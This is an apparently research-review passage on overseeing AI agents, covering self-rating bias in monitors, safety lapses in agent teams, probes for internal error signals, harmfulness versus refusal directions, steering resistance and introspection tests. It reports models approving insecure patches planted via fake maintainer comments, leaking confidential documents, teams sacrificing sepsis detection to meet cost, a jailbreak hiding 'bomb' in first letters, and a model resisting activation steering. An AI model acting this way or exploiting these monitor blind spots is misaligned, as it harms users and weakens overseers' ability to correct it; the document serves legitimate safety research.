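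A critic may still be able to recognise misconduct if someone asks about it. Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries. Reviewers who could read the model's critiques found the planted flaws 50% more often than reviewers who couldn't. The critic had learned mainly from flaws in ordinary summaries, so some of its skill carried over to deliberate ones. However, a misleading summary conflicts with the passage it summarises in much the same way as a careless one. An agent that completes its task by breaking a rule may leave no such conflict for a critic to find.

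Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how models judge both the correctness and the risk of their own actions. They had models write patches for real software problems and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. They also planted comments in the code that appeared to come from a maintainer and asked for insecure practices, such as unsafe database queries. When a model complied, they asked the same model how risky its patch was and whether to approve it. In another test, a model with access to a company's email could leak confidential documents and was then asked to rate the risk of what it had done.

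Models could often recognise the danger. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 when it saw the leak in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when asked straight after its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

The same models therefore had some ability to judge both correctness and safety, and the same change of format weakened both. This doesn't establish that one ability produces the other. Khullar and colleagues used general-purpose models that already had safety training, and only correctness had objective labels, which came from software tests. A better test would train a critic only on mistakes, then see whether it objects to work that succeeded but broke a rule.

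Kimi K2's developers wrote some of the general critic's criteria specifically to stop the model from scoring well without doing the task. They also added a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

### Going easy on its own work

Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and linked this ability to a preference for that writing. Other researchers traced the preference to familiarity. Models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, as their own text is. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found in 2025 that models also prefer output from systems with a similar architecture, so a critic from the same model family may be biased too.

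A model may prefer its own work because that work is better, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. Khullar and colleagues controlled for this by keeping the action the same and changing only how it was presented to the model. They call the resulting leniency self-attribution bias and found it in all ten models they tested, though not in every setting.

In a fresh conversation, a model's correctness ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier message, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. The model's leniency toward its own work raised the ratings of broken patches the most. In one setting, this bias made the model five times as likely to approve insecure patches. Kaddour and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.58 or less for GPT-5.2-Codex,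 so the level clearly depends on the model and the tasks, and the drop is more informative.

The model's ratings of a patch depended on whether the patch appeared in the conversation as something the model had just produced. Telling the model that it had written the patch made very little difference, with average ratings under different statements of authorship typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Giving the model more room to reason had no consistent effect.

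Developers can easily miss that a monitor performs worse on its own work, because they often test it on a fixed set of examples by other authors. On such examples, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patch appeared as the model's own message. An overseer who set an alarm threshold from that test would overestimate how well the monitor performs on its own work.

A simple remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating. This takes more compute, because a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse computation the model has already done. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in long agent runs is uncertain.

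### Why reviewers in a team can miss the danger

Reviewing work in separate conversations isn't enough if every reviewer assumes that safety is another agent's job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight coders. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in this scenario if the program misses it. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient.

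The agents couldn't meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs $1,445 per patient. The experiment measured how much safety the agents gave up to save money. Teams using Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the same model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6, about 36 for Opus 4.7, and 1 to 5 for the other two models.

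The researchers tried adding reviewers for each coder, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap. They then told the reviewers to test the whole system's safety and request changes if they found a problem, but that didn't reliably close it either.

Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. This agent was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. The manager could also write a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Averaged over the five models, the changes compare with an ordinary team as follows:

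| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

The gain from group chat was not statistically significant.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the problem once they noticed it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The researchers observed the behaviours but didn't assign them at random, so this figure is weaker evidence than the effects of the arrangements.

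Results were less clear on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Adding a safety lead alone produced almost no average improvement, but adding a lead with a safety document produced an improvement of 8.5 points. The three behaviours explained little of the gap. Responsibility is probably only part of the explanation, and a model's result on one task poorly predicts how a team will behave on another.

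### Adding an alignment check to quality review

Seth Herd's proposal, System 2 alignment, would add questions about rules and goals to the reviews that agents already carry out for quality. Before the agent used a tool or changed its goals or memory, the review would check whether the action might harm someone, waste the user's money or conflict with a written set of principles, and could refer the decision to a human. It would also check for changes of belief that alter what a goal means. For example, an agent told to help people might decide that "person" includes any intelligent being.

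Herd expects that an agent asked whether it wants to carry out its own plan will usually say yes, and so recommends using a different model or a fresh copy as the reviewer. Khullar and colleagues' results support this advice, but they also weaken the claim that the check would be nearly free, because the cheapest form of review, a follow-up question, is the one with this bias. Herd suggests saving money by reserving thorough review for important decisions. That requires a way to identify them, and a harmful action that looks routine would get only a light review.

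A reviewer also depends on the model's written reasoning, and Herd warns that heavy reinforcement learning could move useful reasoning out of the text and into the model's activations. The reviewer could still inspect a proposed action, but it might not be able to tell why the agent proposed it. Even if the reviewer rejected the action, the agent could keep looking for another way to carry out the same plan. Herd has no good solution to this and doesn't claim to know whether the approach would work for highly capable agents.

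In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, the safety reviewers already had instructions much like the ones Herd proposes, but the teams still missed sepsis cases that a single agent would have caught. An alignment check seems more likely to work if one reviewer is responsible for the whole result, can test it, and has the authority to change it.

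## Error and anomaly signals inside the network

An overseer with access to an agent's network can read its activations while it works, as well as its plans and messages, which show only what the agent has put into words. The overseer doesn't have to ask the agent anything to read its activations, so the signal doesn't depend on how the agent describes itself.

An overseer has more reason to rely on such a signal if the network also needs it for its own work.

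### Telling a used signal from an idle one

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so researchers also alter a feature while the network is running and see whether its behaviour changes.

Many features correspond to a direction, which is a list of numbers with one entry for each activation. Take a tiny network with two activations, h = (2, 1), and a feature with direction d = (0.6, 0.8). The strength of the feature is h·d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. To remove it, researchers subtract that amount of the direction:

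h − (h·d)d = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The strength along d is now zero. Adding more of the direction, h + αd, amplifies the feature. With α = 3, this gives (3.8, 3.4), and the strength rises to 5. Adding a direction like this is called activation steering.

If removing a feature stops a behaviour and amplifying the feature causes it, the network probably uses the feature to produce that behaviour. But any change to the activations can do general damage, so researchers need to compare the results with those of a random change of similar size. Amplifying a feature too much may also produce effects that it never has at its normal strength. If removing the feature changes nothing, the network may still use it but have another way to produce the same behaviour.

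### Value estimates

In actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. After each step, the training algorithm calculates the same kind of difference as in the reward-learning account of the brain's error signal:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after the step, r is any reward received, and γ is a discount on later rewards. If δ is negative, training makes that step less likely in future.

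If the critic is a separate network, the actor can run without it after training. An overseer could keep the critic running and treat a sudden fall in its estimate as a warning, but this would not detect misconduct that earns reward.

A language model may also contain its own value estimate. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer correctly. The probes worked almost as well when limited to less than 1% of the activations in a layer. Other activations followed changes in the estimate, peaking when the model made unexpected progress and dropping when it made a logical mistake.

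Xu and colleagues then set the most predictive 1% of activations in one layer to zero. Averaged over four layers, this lowered a model's score on a set of maths problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, while zeroing random activations left it at 74.6%. In one of those layers, zeroing the most predictive activations cut scores on three reasoning tests by 16 to 40 percentage points but changed scores on two factual recall tests by less than 4 points.

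This looks like a signal the model needs for reasoning. But Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because the selected activations overlap with unusually large ones, and removing those could do damage for other reasons. The difference between the tests doesn't rule this out, because small faults have more chances to accumulate in a long calculation than in a short factual answer.

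### Probes that predict whether an answer is right

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write something like "wait", and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning of six open-weight models at such words. They used another model to check each intermediate answer against the correct one, and trained a small probe on the activations at the end of each piece to predict whether its answer was correct.

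For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it exceeded 0.9 on the harder AIME competition. Calibration error was mostly 0.10 or less. Some of the information was available before the model wrote an answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79% but was already about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning.

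The researchers also used the probe to stop the model once an answer looked good enough. Without early stopping, the model got 88.6% of the MATH problems right. Stopping when the probe's estimate passed 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% less text, and a threshold of 0.85 gave 88.2% accuracy with 24% less text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model contains information about correctness but fails to exploit it. Their experiment does show that the model uses that information poorly when deciding when to stop. But they didn't remove the signal, so the model may still use it for something else, such as deciding when to try a different method.

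At least some internal checks affect behaviour. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads (components that move information between words) stopped the model from verifying its answers. They found similar components in a general reasoning model.

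*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest claim that a model can have an error signal it doesn't use. For one small model, a probe separated right from wrong solutions to maths problems with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. On a scale of 1 to 5, that stated confidence averaged 4.87 when the model was right and 4.55 when it was wrong. After the first step of reasoning, the probe already had an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier that read only the text of that step had 0.59. The probe's AUROC was lower in four other models, ranging from 0.72 to 0.85.

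Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the signal to improve the answers, and concluded that it is "diagnostic, not causal". Subtracting the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Asking the model to retry when the probe signalled an error didn't help. When the model wrote 12 solutions and the probe was used to choose one, the choice was right 62% of the time, compared with 75% for the most common answer. Blending in activations from a correct solution made the small model's output incoherent.

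This conclusion goes further than the tests allow. Removing an error signal would not be expected to correct the error, even if the model uses that signal. A better test would be whether the model double-checks its work less often without it. The method may also have caused the incoherent output, since *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites experiments in which moving activations from a failed chain of reasoning into another run produced the correct answer.

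The probe may also choose poorly among 12 solutions because it mainly recognises hard problems. When Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the small model's probe scores differed by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found something similar in models that pass each word through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, once the probe had information about difficulty, activations added little when comparing answers across questions, but they still helped to distinguish two answers to the same question.

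An overseer can use a signal that the model itself does not use. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a probe's score determines when a model sends a question to a teacher model, and the same method could send the question to a person. Recognising hard problems is useful for this, but much less useful for finding the one faulty solution among several to the same problem.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

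The best evidence that an internal signal controls a model's behaviour comes from research on whether the model recognises a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. The study tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

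One latent was active mainly on known names and another mainly on unknown ones, across all four categories. Amplifying the "unknown" latent made the smaller model refuse almost every question, even about a famous player. Changing the weights so that the network could no longer produce that feature greatly reduced refusals. Amplifying the "known" latent led the model to invent facts about a player who didn't exist. Part of the mechanism is that the "unknown" latent reduces attention to the name in later parts of the network, which makes it harder for them to retrieve facts about it.

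The sparse autoencoder was trained on the model before its chat training, yet its features controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. This is a small example of the reuse that overseers hope for, although the developers had specifically trained the model to decline questions it couldn't answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model said it had no record of him. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it named a sport, apparently at random. Suppressing the same features in a question about Michael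 Jordan sometimes made the model sound unsure.

The mechanism can also fail without any interference. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His familiar name had partly suppressed the "can't answer" features, although the model couldn't recall any of his papers. People made much the same mistake when familiar numbers in an arithmetic problem made them feel they could remember the answer. An overseer can therefore use this signal to judge whether the model is likely to answer, which is different from whether the answer will be right. Ferrando and colleagues found another latent that predicted errors on questions the model chose to answer, but with an AUROC of only 0.73.

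Ferrando and colleagues had to steer the features with a strength about twice the model's total activation at that point. Lindsey and colleagues also needed unusually strong interventions, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. They take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

### Recognising harm and refusing are separate

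An overseer concerned with misuse would want to know whether the model recognises a request as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined activations at two points in the prompt. Activations at the end of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model then gave the wrong response. By the end of the whole prompt, a few tokens later, the clusters instead reflected whether the model would refuse.

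Both groupings might be about harm, if the model accepts some harmful requests because it misjudges them. To test this, the researchers added a question to each instruction asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", although the same steering made the model refuse when the question wasn't added.

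The harmfulness signal can therefore influence refusal, but some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training) suppressed the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact. Further training that taught the model to comply with harmful requests had the same effect. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that reads the harmfulness signal directly. On prompts that used persuasion against the Qwen2 model, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content.

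Here an overseer gains by reading the harmfulness signal directly instead of relying on the model's response. But once the model has stopped acting on that signal, training its behaviour no longer helps preserve the signal. The signal survived the retraining in this study, but it might not survive much longer training or a different kind. *HARC* (2026) describes a different remedy, training the model to keep the harmfulness and refusal directions coupled.

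Some attacks work before the model detects that a request is harmful. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four words and asked how to make one. The model assembled the word letter by letter without representing its meaning. Features for harmful requests were only weakly active even after it had written the word, and it began to comply before stopping. A detector that read the activations at the end of the prompt would probably have missed this request.

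### A model that resists steering

Steering lets an overseer change a model's behaviour as well as study it, for example by amplifying a feature linked to honesty. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that one model sometimes recovers while it is still being steered.

Researchers gave five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and amplified an unrelated latent throughout each answer. They set the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability while they amplified a latent related to body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and started again. Its first attempt scored 0 and its second scored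 75.

Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and improved in 3.8%. Each of the other four models improved in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 answers. Llama-3.3-70B was the largest model, but the study can't separate the effect of size from that of design or training. It also counted only explicit restarts, so it may have missed silent recoveries.

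To find latents involved in the recovery, the researchers compared questions paired with their own answers to questions paired with answers to something else, and found 26 latents that responded differently. Setting these to zero cut the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, or from about 185 answers to 137. Zeroing random latents with similar activity didn't reduce it. On 20 new questions the rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only about three answers in 240. The latents seem to contribute, though most recoveries still happened with them set to zero. Some were more active on relevant answers, so they don't simply signal that a response is off topic.

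A model might restart its answer simply because it reads its own irrelevant text, without detecting anything in its activations. To test this, the researchers turned steering off and gave the model the opening of an off-topic answer it had produced under steering, presented as the start of its own answer. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases on comparable questions, and only about half of those restarts helped. The text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering makes it harder for the model both to notice the problem and to recover.

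That leaves the question of how the model stays on topic afterwards. Relevant text might help by itself, because a model tends to continue in the same vein as what it has just written. For 447 recoveries, the researchers compared steered text in three conditions:

| What came before | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| Relevant text of matched length, written without steering | 30.4 |
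| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

Relevant text raised the score by 21.8 points and the model's own restart raised it by 45.8, so recent relevant text accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest several explanations for the rest. The wording of the restart may be especially effective, or restarting may activate other mechanisms. The model may also use the disturbance to identify what to suppress, whether or not it could report the injected concept. Selection may also inflate the 45.8-point gain, because the 447 cases were ones in which the model had improved its answer.

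Resistance of this kind could help keep a model on task when someone tampers with its activations to make it misbehave. It would also work against overseers who steer the model to correct it, because the mechanism opposes anything that pulls the model away from its current task, whether or not the change is authorised. Greater resistance could therefore make a well-behaved model safer, but also make a badly behaved one harder to correct.

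Resistance is also easy to strengthen. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, and its rate of successful recovery to 14.8%. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often but didn't raise the share of restarts that helped, so an overseer who counted restarts would have overestimated the improvement.

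At 3.8%, resistance is still a small obstacle to correcting a model. It could be even rarer for safety-related steering, because models have trouble recognising abstract steering as abnormal, and honesty and caution are abstract. McKenzie and colleagues chose concrete topics for this reason. But they didn't test steering towards honesty or harmful behaviour, and their models are much weaker than the leading ones in late 2026. Resistance also complicates experiments that remove a feature to see whether the network uses it, because if the network compensates for the removal, the feature will look unused.

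### Where internal signals break

Probes often become less reliable on new topics. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training probes on one kind of problem and using them on another. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter model, with AUROC first and calibration error in brackets. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
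| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

The probe trained on school maths was little better than chance on logic puzzles. The one trained on logic puzzles ranked AIME answers well, but its estimates were off by 31 percentage points on average, so a threshold that worked on the puzzles would be misleading on AIME. Differences in difficulty may partly explain the poor calibration on AIME. About 77% of the model's intermediate answers were right on MATH and only 35% on AIME, so a probe trained on MATH would tend to expect too many right answers. For harmful requests, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the harmfulness direction varies between types of harm, so a detector built on one type may miss another.

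A probe also learns only the distinction in its labels. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that labelling the final answer as right or wrong doesn't identify the kind of failure or the step where it happened. The problem is worse for misconduct, because a probe trained on test results learns to count a patch that passes its tests but leaks passwords as a success. Methods that don't need labels are weaker so far. One looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite values, and it reached an AUROC of 0.72 on the maths problems where Yuan and colleagues' probe, which was trained on labels, reached 0.95.

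Most of this research uses open-weight models, because anyone can read their activations. People outside the leading companies usually see only a closed model's text, so they can't build these probes or repeat the interventions. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku came from Anthropic, which made the model, and even with full access its method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried. An outside overseer would need access to the activations or would have to trust the developer's reading of them. A probe built for one model also may not work on its successor. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found still worked after chat training, but a network trained from scratch will arrange its activations differently, so someone will have to label examples and test the probe again.

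## What models can report about their internal states

People can ask a model what is happening inside it even when they can't access its activations, as with closed models. Asking takes little effort and produces an answer in plain words. But a language model would give a fluent answer whether or not it had any access to its own states, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts.

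### Why a convincing answer proves little

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) discuss a model that described the process behind its own "creative" writing. They argue that the description isn't introspection. The model could have assembled it from what writers say about their work, much as people who can't observe the causes of their behaviour give a plausible explanation instead.

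Even leading models get simple facts about themselves wrong. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) ran quick tests without a system prompt, the hidden instructions that usually tell a chatbot which model it is. The latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI correctly named their model family but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the lower-tier Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on a capability index. Variengien suspects that these self-descriptions come more from text about older models than from evidence of the model's own behaviour.

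An accurate report can be equally uninformative. A model that calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, may simply be repeating what it learned in training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore sets four conditions for introspective awareness:

- The report is accurate.
- The report depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
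- That dependence runs through the network. A model that works out its state by rereading its own output doesn't qualify.
- The network represents the fact that it is in this state before or while it reports it. If someone stimulates a model so that it writes "love" after "I am thinking about", the model may have had no such representation.

Lindsey's experiments test the first three conditions and provide only indirect evidence for the fourth.

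### Concept injection step by step

A model's report is easiest to check when the researcher already knows the right answer. Lindsey arranges this by using activation steering to put a known concept into the network, then asking the model about it.

1. To build a vector for "bread", Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations in one layer just before the reply. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves the part specific to bread. In a tiny network with two activations, if bread gives (5, 2) and the average is (3, 3), the vector is (2, −1).
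2. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half of the trials. On an injection trial, Lindsey multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations in that layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer.
3. The prompt asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. Another model scores the answer. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, claims a detection, names the right concept, and claims the detection before naming the concept. Without the last requirement, the model could write "bread" under the influence of the vector, notice the odd word in its own text and infer the rest.

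When researchers injected the representation of a concept into Claude Opus 4.1's activations, the model detected and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, Anthropic's production models never claimed to detect one.

The model was best at detecting concepts that Lindsey injected about two thirds of the way through the network. When he injected a concept in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned it without reporting anything unusual, or did so only after writing the word. A weak injection usually went unreported, while a very strong one dominated the answer, as when the model injected with "dust" claimed to see a speck of dust. The model was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors needed to be much larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then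 the model reported only 9 out of 100.

When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey also injected the bread vector into the activations before that reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to judge whether an output was its own. Someone who can alter those activations can therefore make the model claim an intention it never had.

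### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). At the best layer, Qwen reported a detection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

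Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Excluding "apple", the guesses still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the content, a wrong guess should at least be related to the right answer.

The timing of Qwen's guesses supports the same conclusion. Its wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while its right ones often came much later. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering Qwen at the end of the prompt, it claimed to detect an injection about as often as before, but for injections in later layers it mentioned the right concept far less. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, and that continued steering then pushes the right word into the answer.

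The control questions complicate the claim about detection. One was whether another model had received an injection, and at many layers steering produced "yes" to it as often as to the original question. At those layers the models were probably just inclined to agree. At one layer where the rates for the two questions differed, Qwen still reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of answers, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The rate for the original question was higher than for any of the controls, so a real effect seems to remain, but the raw detection rate exaggerates it.

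### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model can also deny an injection even though it carries information about it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers steered the model only while it processed the first exchange in a conversation, then removed the steering vector and asked about the injection. Language models store and reuse some of their computations for earlier text, so the injection could still influence the answer. The researchers had fixed the wording of the first exchange, so the model couldn't infer the injection from strange output.

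With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. Someone watching only the model's answers would have concluded that it detected nothing. The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts a network's intermediate activations into the word probabilities they would produce if the network stopped there. Injected and normal trials began to differ at about layer 48 of 64. By around layer 60, the probability of "yes" after an injection was close to 100%, but it fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

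Much more of the signal reached the output when the researchers added the abstract of Lindsey's paper to the prompt, along with a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

The prompt's wording affected the results in ways nobody can yet explain. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked well without any document, and best with a page of meaningless filler text. Falsely telling the model that someone had retrained its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, so a prompt that makes one model more forthcoming may make another less forthcoming.

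*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the denials. Working mainly with Google's Gemma3-27B, the researchers found "gate" features late in the network that promote the answer "No" by default. An injection activates many weak features in earlier layers, which together suppress the gates and allow the model to report a detection. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal level during an injection, detections fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they made the model begin its answer with "yes", resetting the gates reduced its ability to name the concept much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detecting and naming therefore seem to depend on largely separate parts of the network, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

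The ability to tell whether an injection has occurred came from training after pretraining. The pretrained version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. To find when this changes, Macar and colleagues examined OLMo-3.1-32B, a model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. False alarms disappeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and training on the better answers alone didn't remove them. The pairs could come from any subject, so the ability seems to have been a by-product of this training.

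Later training also taught the model to withhold some reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3%. Training a single vector to encourage accurate reports raised the detection rate on new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. Macar and colleagues also cite work by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa, who trained models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy but found that the training weakened refusals. A developer who wants a model to report more may have to repair its safety training afterwards.

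### Neurofeedback and privileged access

In neurofeedback, people watch a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to recognise or change it. Li Ji-An and colleagues adapted this method for language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They gave a model short sentences about everyday behaviour, such as a parent telling a crying baby that they love her. For each sentence, they measured how strongly the model's activations pointed along a chosen direction and labelled the result high or low. The model then saw a series of labelled sentences and had to predict the label of a new one, without being told what the labels meant.

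The models did better than chance for some directions and could also shift their activations along those directions when asked. They did best when a direction had a clear meaning and accounted for much of the variation in the activations. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their activation space.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that the models were monitoring their activations at all. They argue that a test of introspection must require privileged access, meaning that nobody could get the right answer from the input alone. It must also require second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "my normal state has changed".

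The neurofeedback test fails the first condition. Singh and colleagues trained simple probes on the word representations that enter the network's first layer, and these probes predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. The researchers also shuffled the original ethical labels used to choose a direction, so that the direction no longer corresponded to anything meaningful in the text. The models' accuracy then fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

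The same problem affected a test in which models had to report whether their own knowledge or a false statement in the prompt influenced them more. For example, if a model knew that the capital of France was Paris but the prompt suggested Rome, it had to place the strength of each belief in one of three groups. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time, while probes given only a pair of names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", were right 48% to 57% of the time.

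These controls show that the models could have succeeded without looking inward, but they don't prove that the models did. The shuffled-label result also fits the view of Ji-An and colleagues, who expected models to fail on directions without a clear meaning. But it makes their main finding less useful to an overseer, because the small part of the activation space that models can report may simply be the part that anyone could predict from the text.

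### Do models notice injections or just oddity?

Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text is the same with and without the vector. Singh and colleagues question whether it meets the second. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so the model's answers can't show which one it detects.

To separate the two, they added trials without an injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the ordinary trials, but often classified the obsession trials as injections too. The researchers then added a third answer option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

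Singh and colleagues add that even a model that passed this test might not be introspecting. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded a certain size. It would be accurate and have privileged access, but it would represent nothing about its own states. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models lack introspection, and they expect training could teach models to tell the two kinds of trial apart.

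Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that they claim only that a model can report an intervention, not that it monitors itself in this stronger sense. They haven't tested whether the signal in the middle layers distinguishes an injection from a manipulated prompt. They also accept Lederman and Mahowald's point that a trace of the injected concept may persist in the network without the network detecting that it is unusual.

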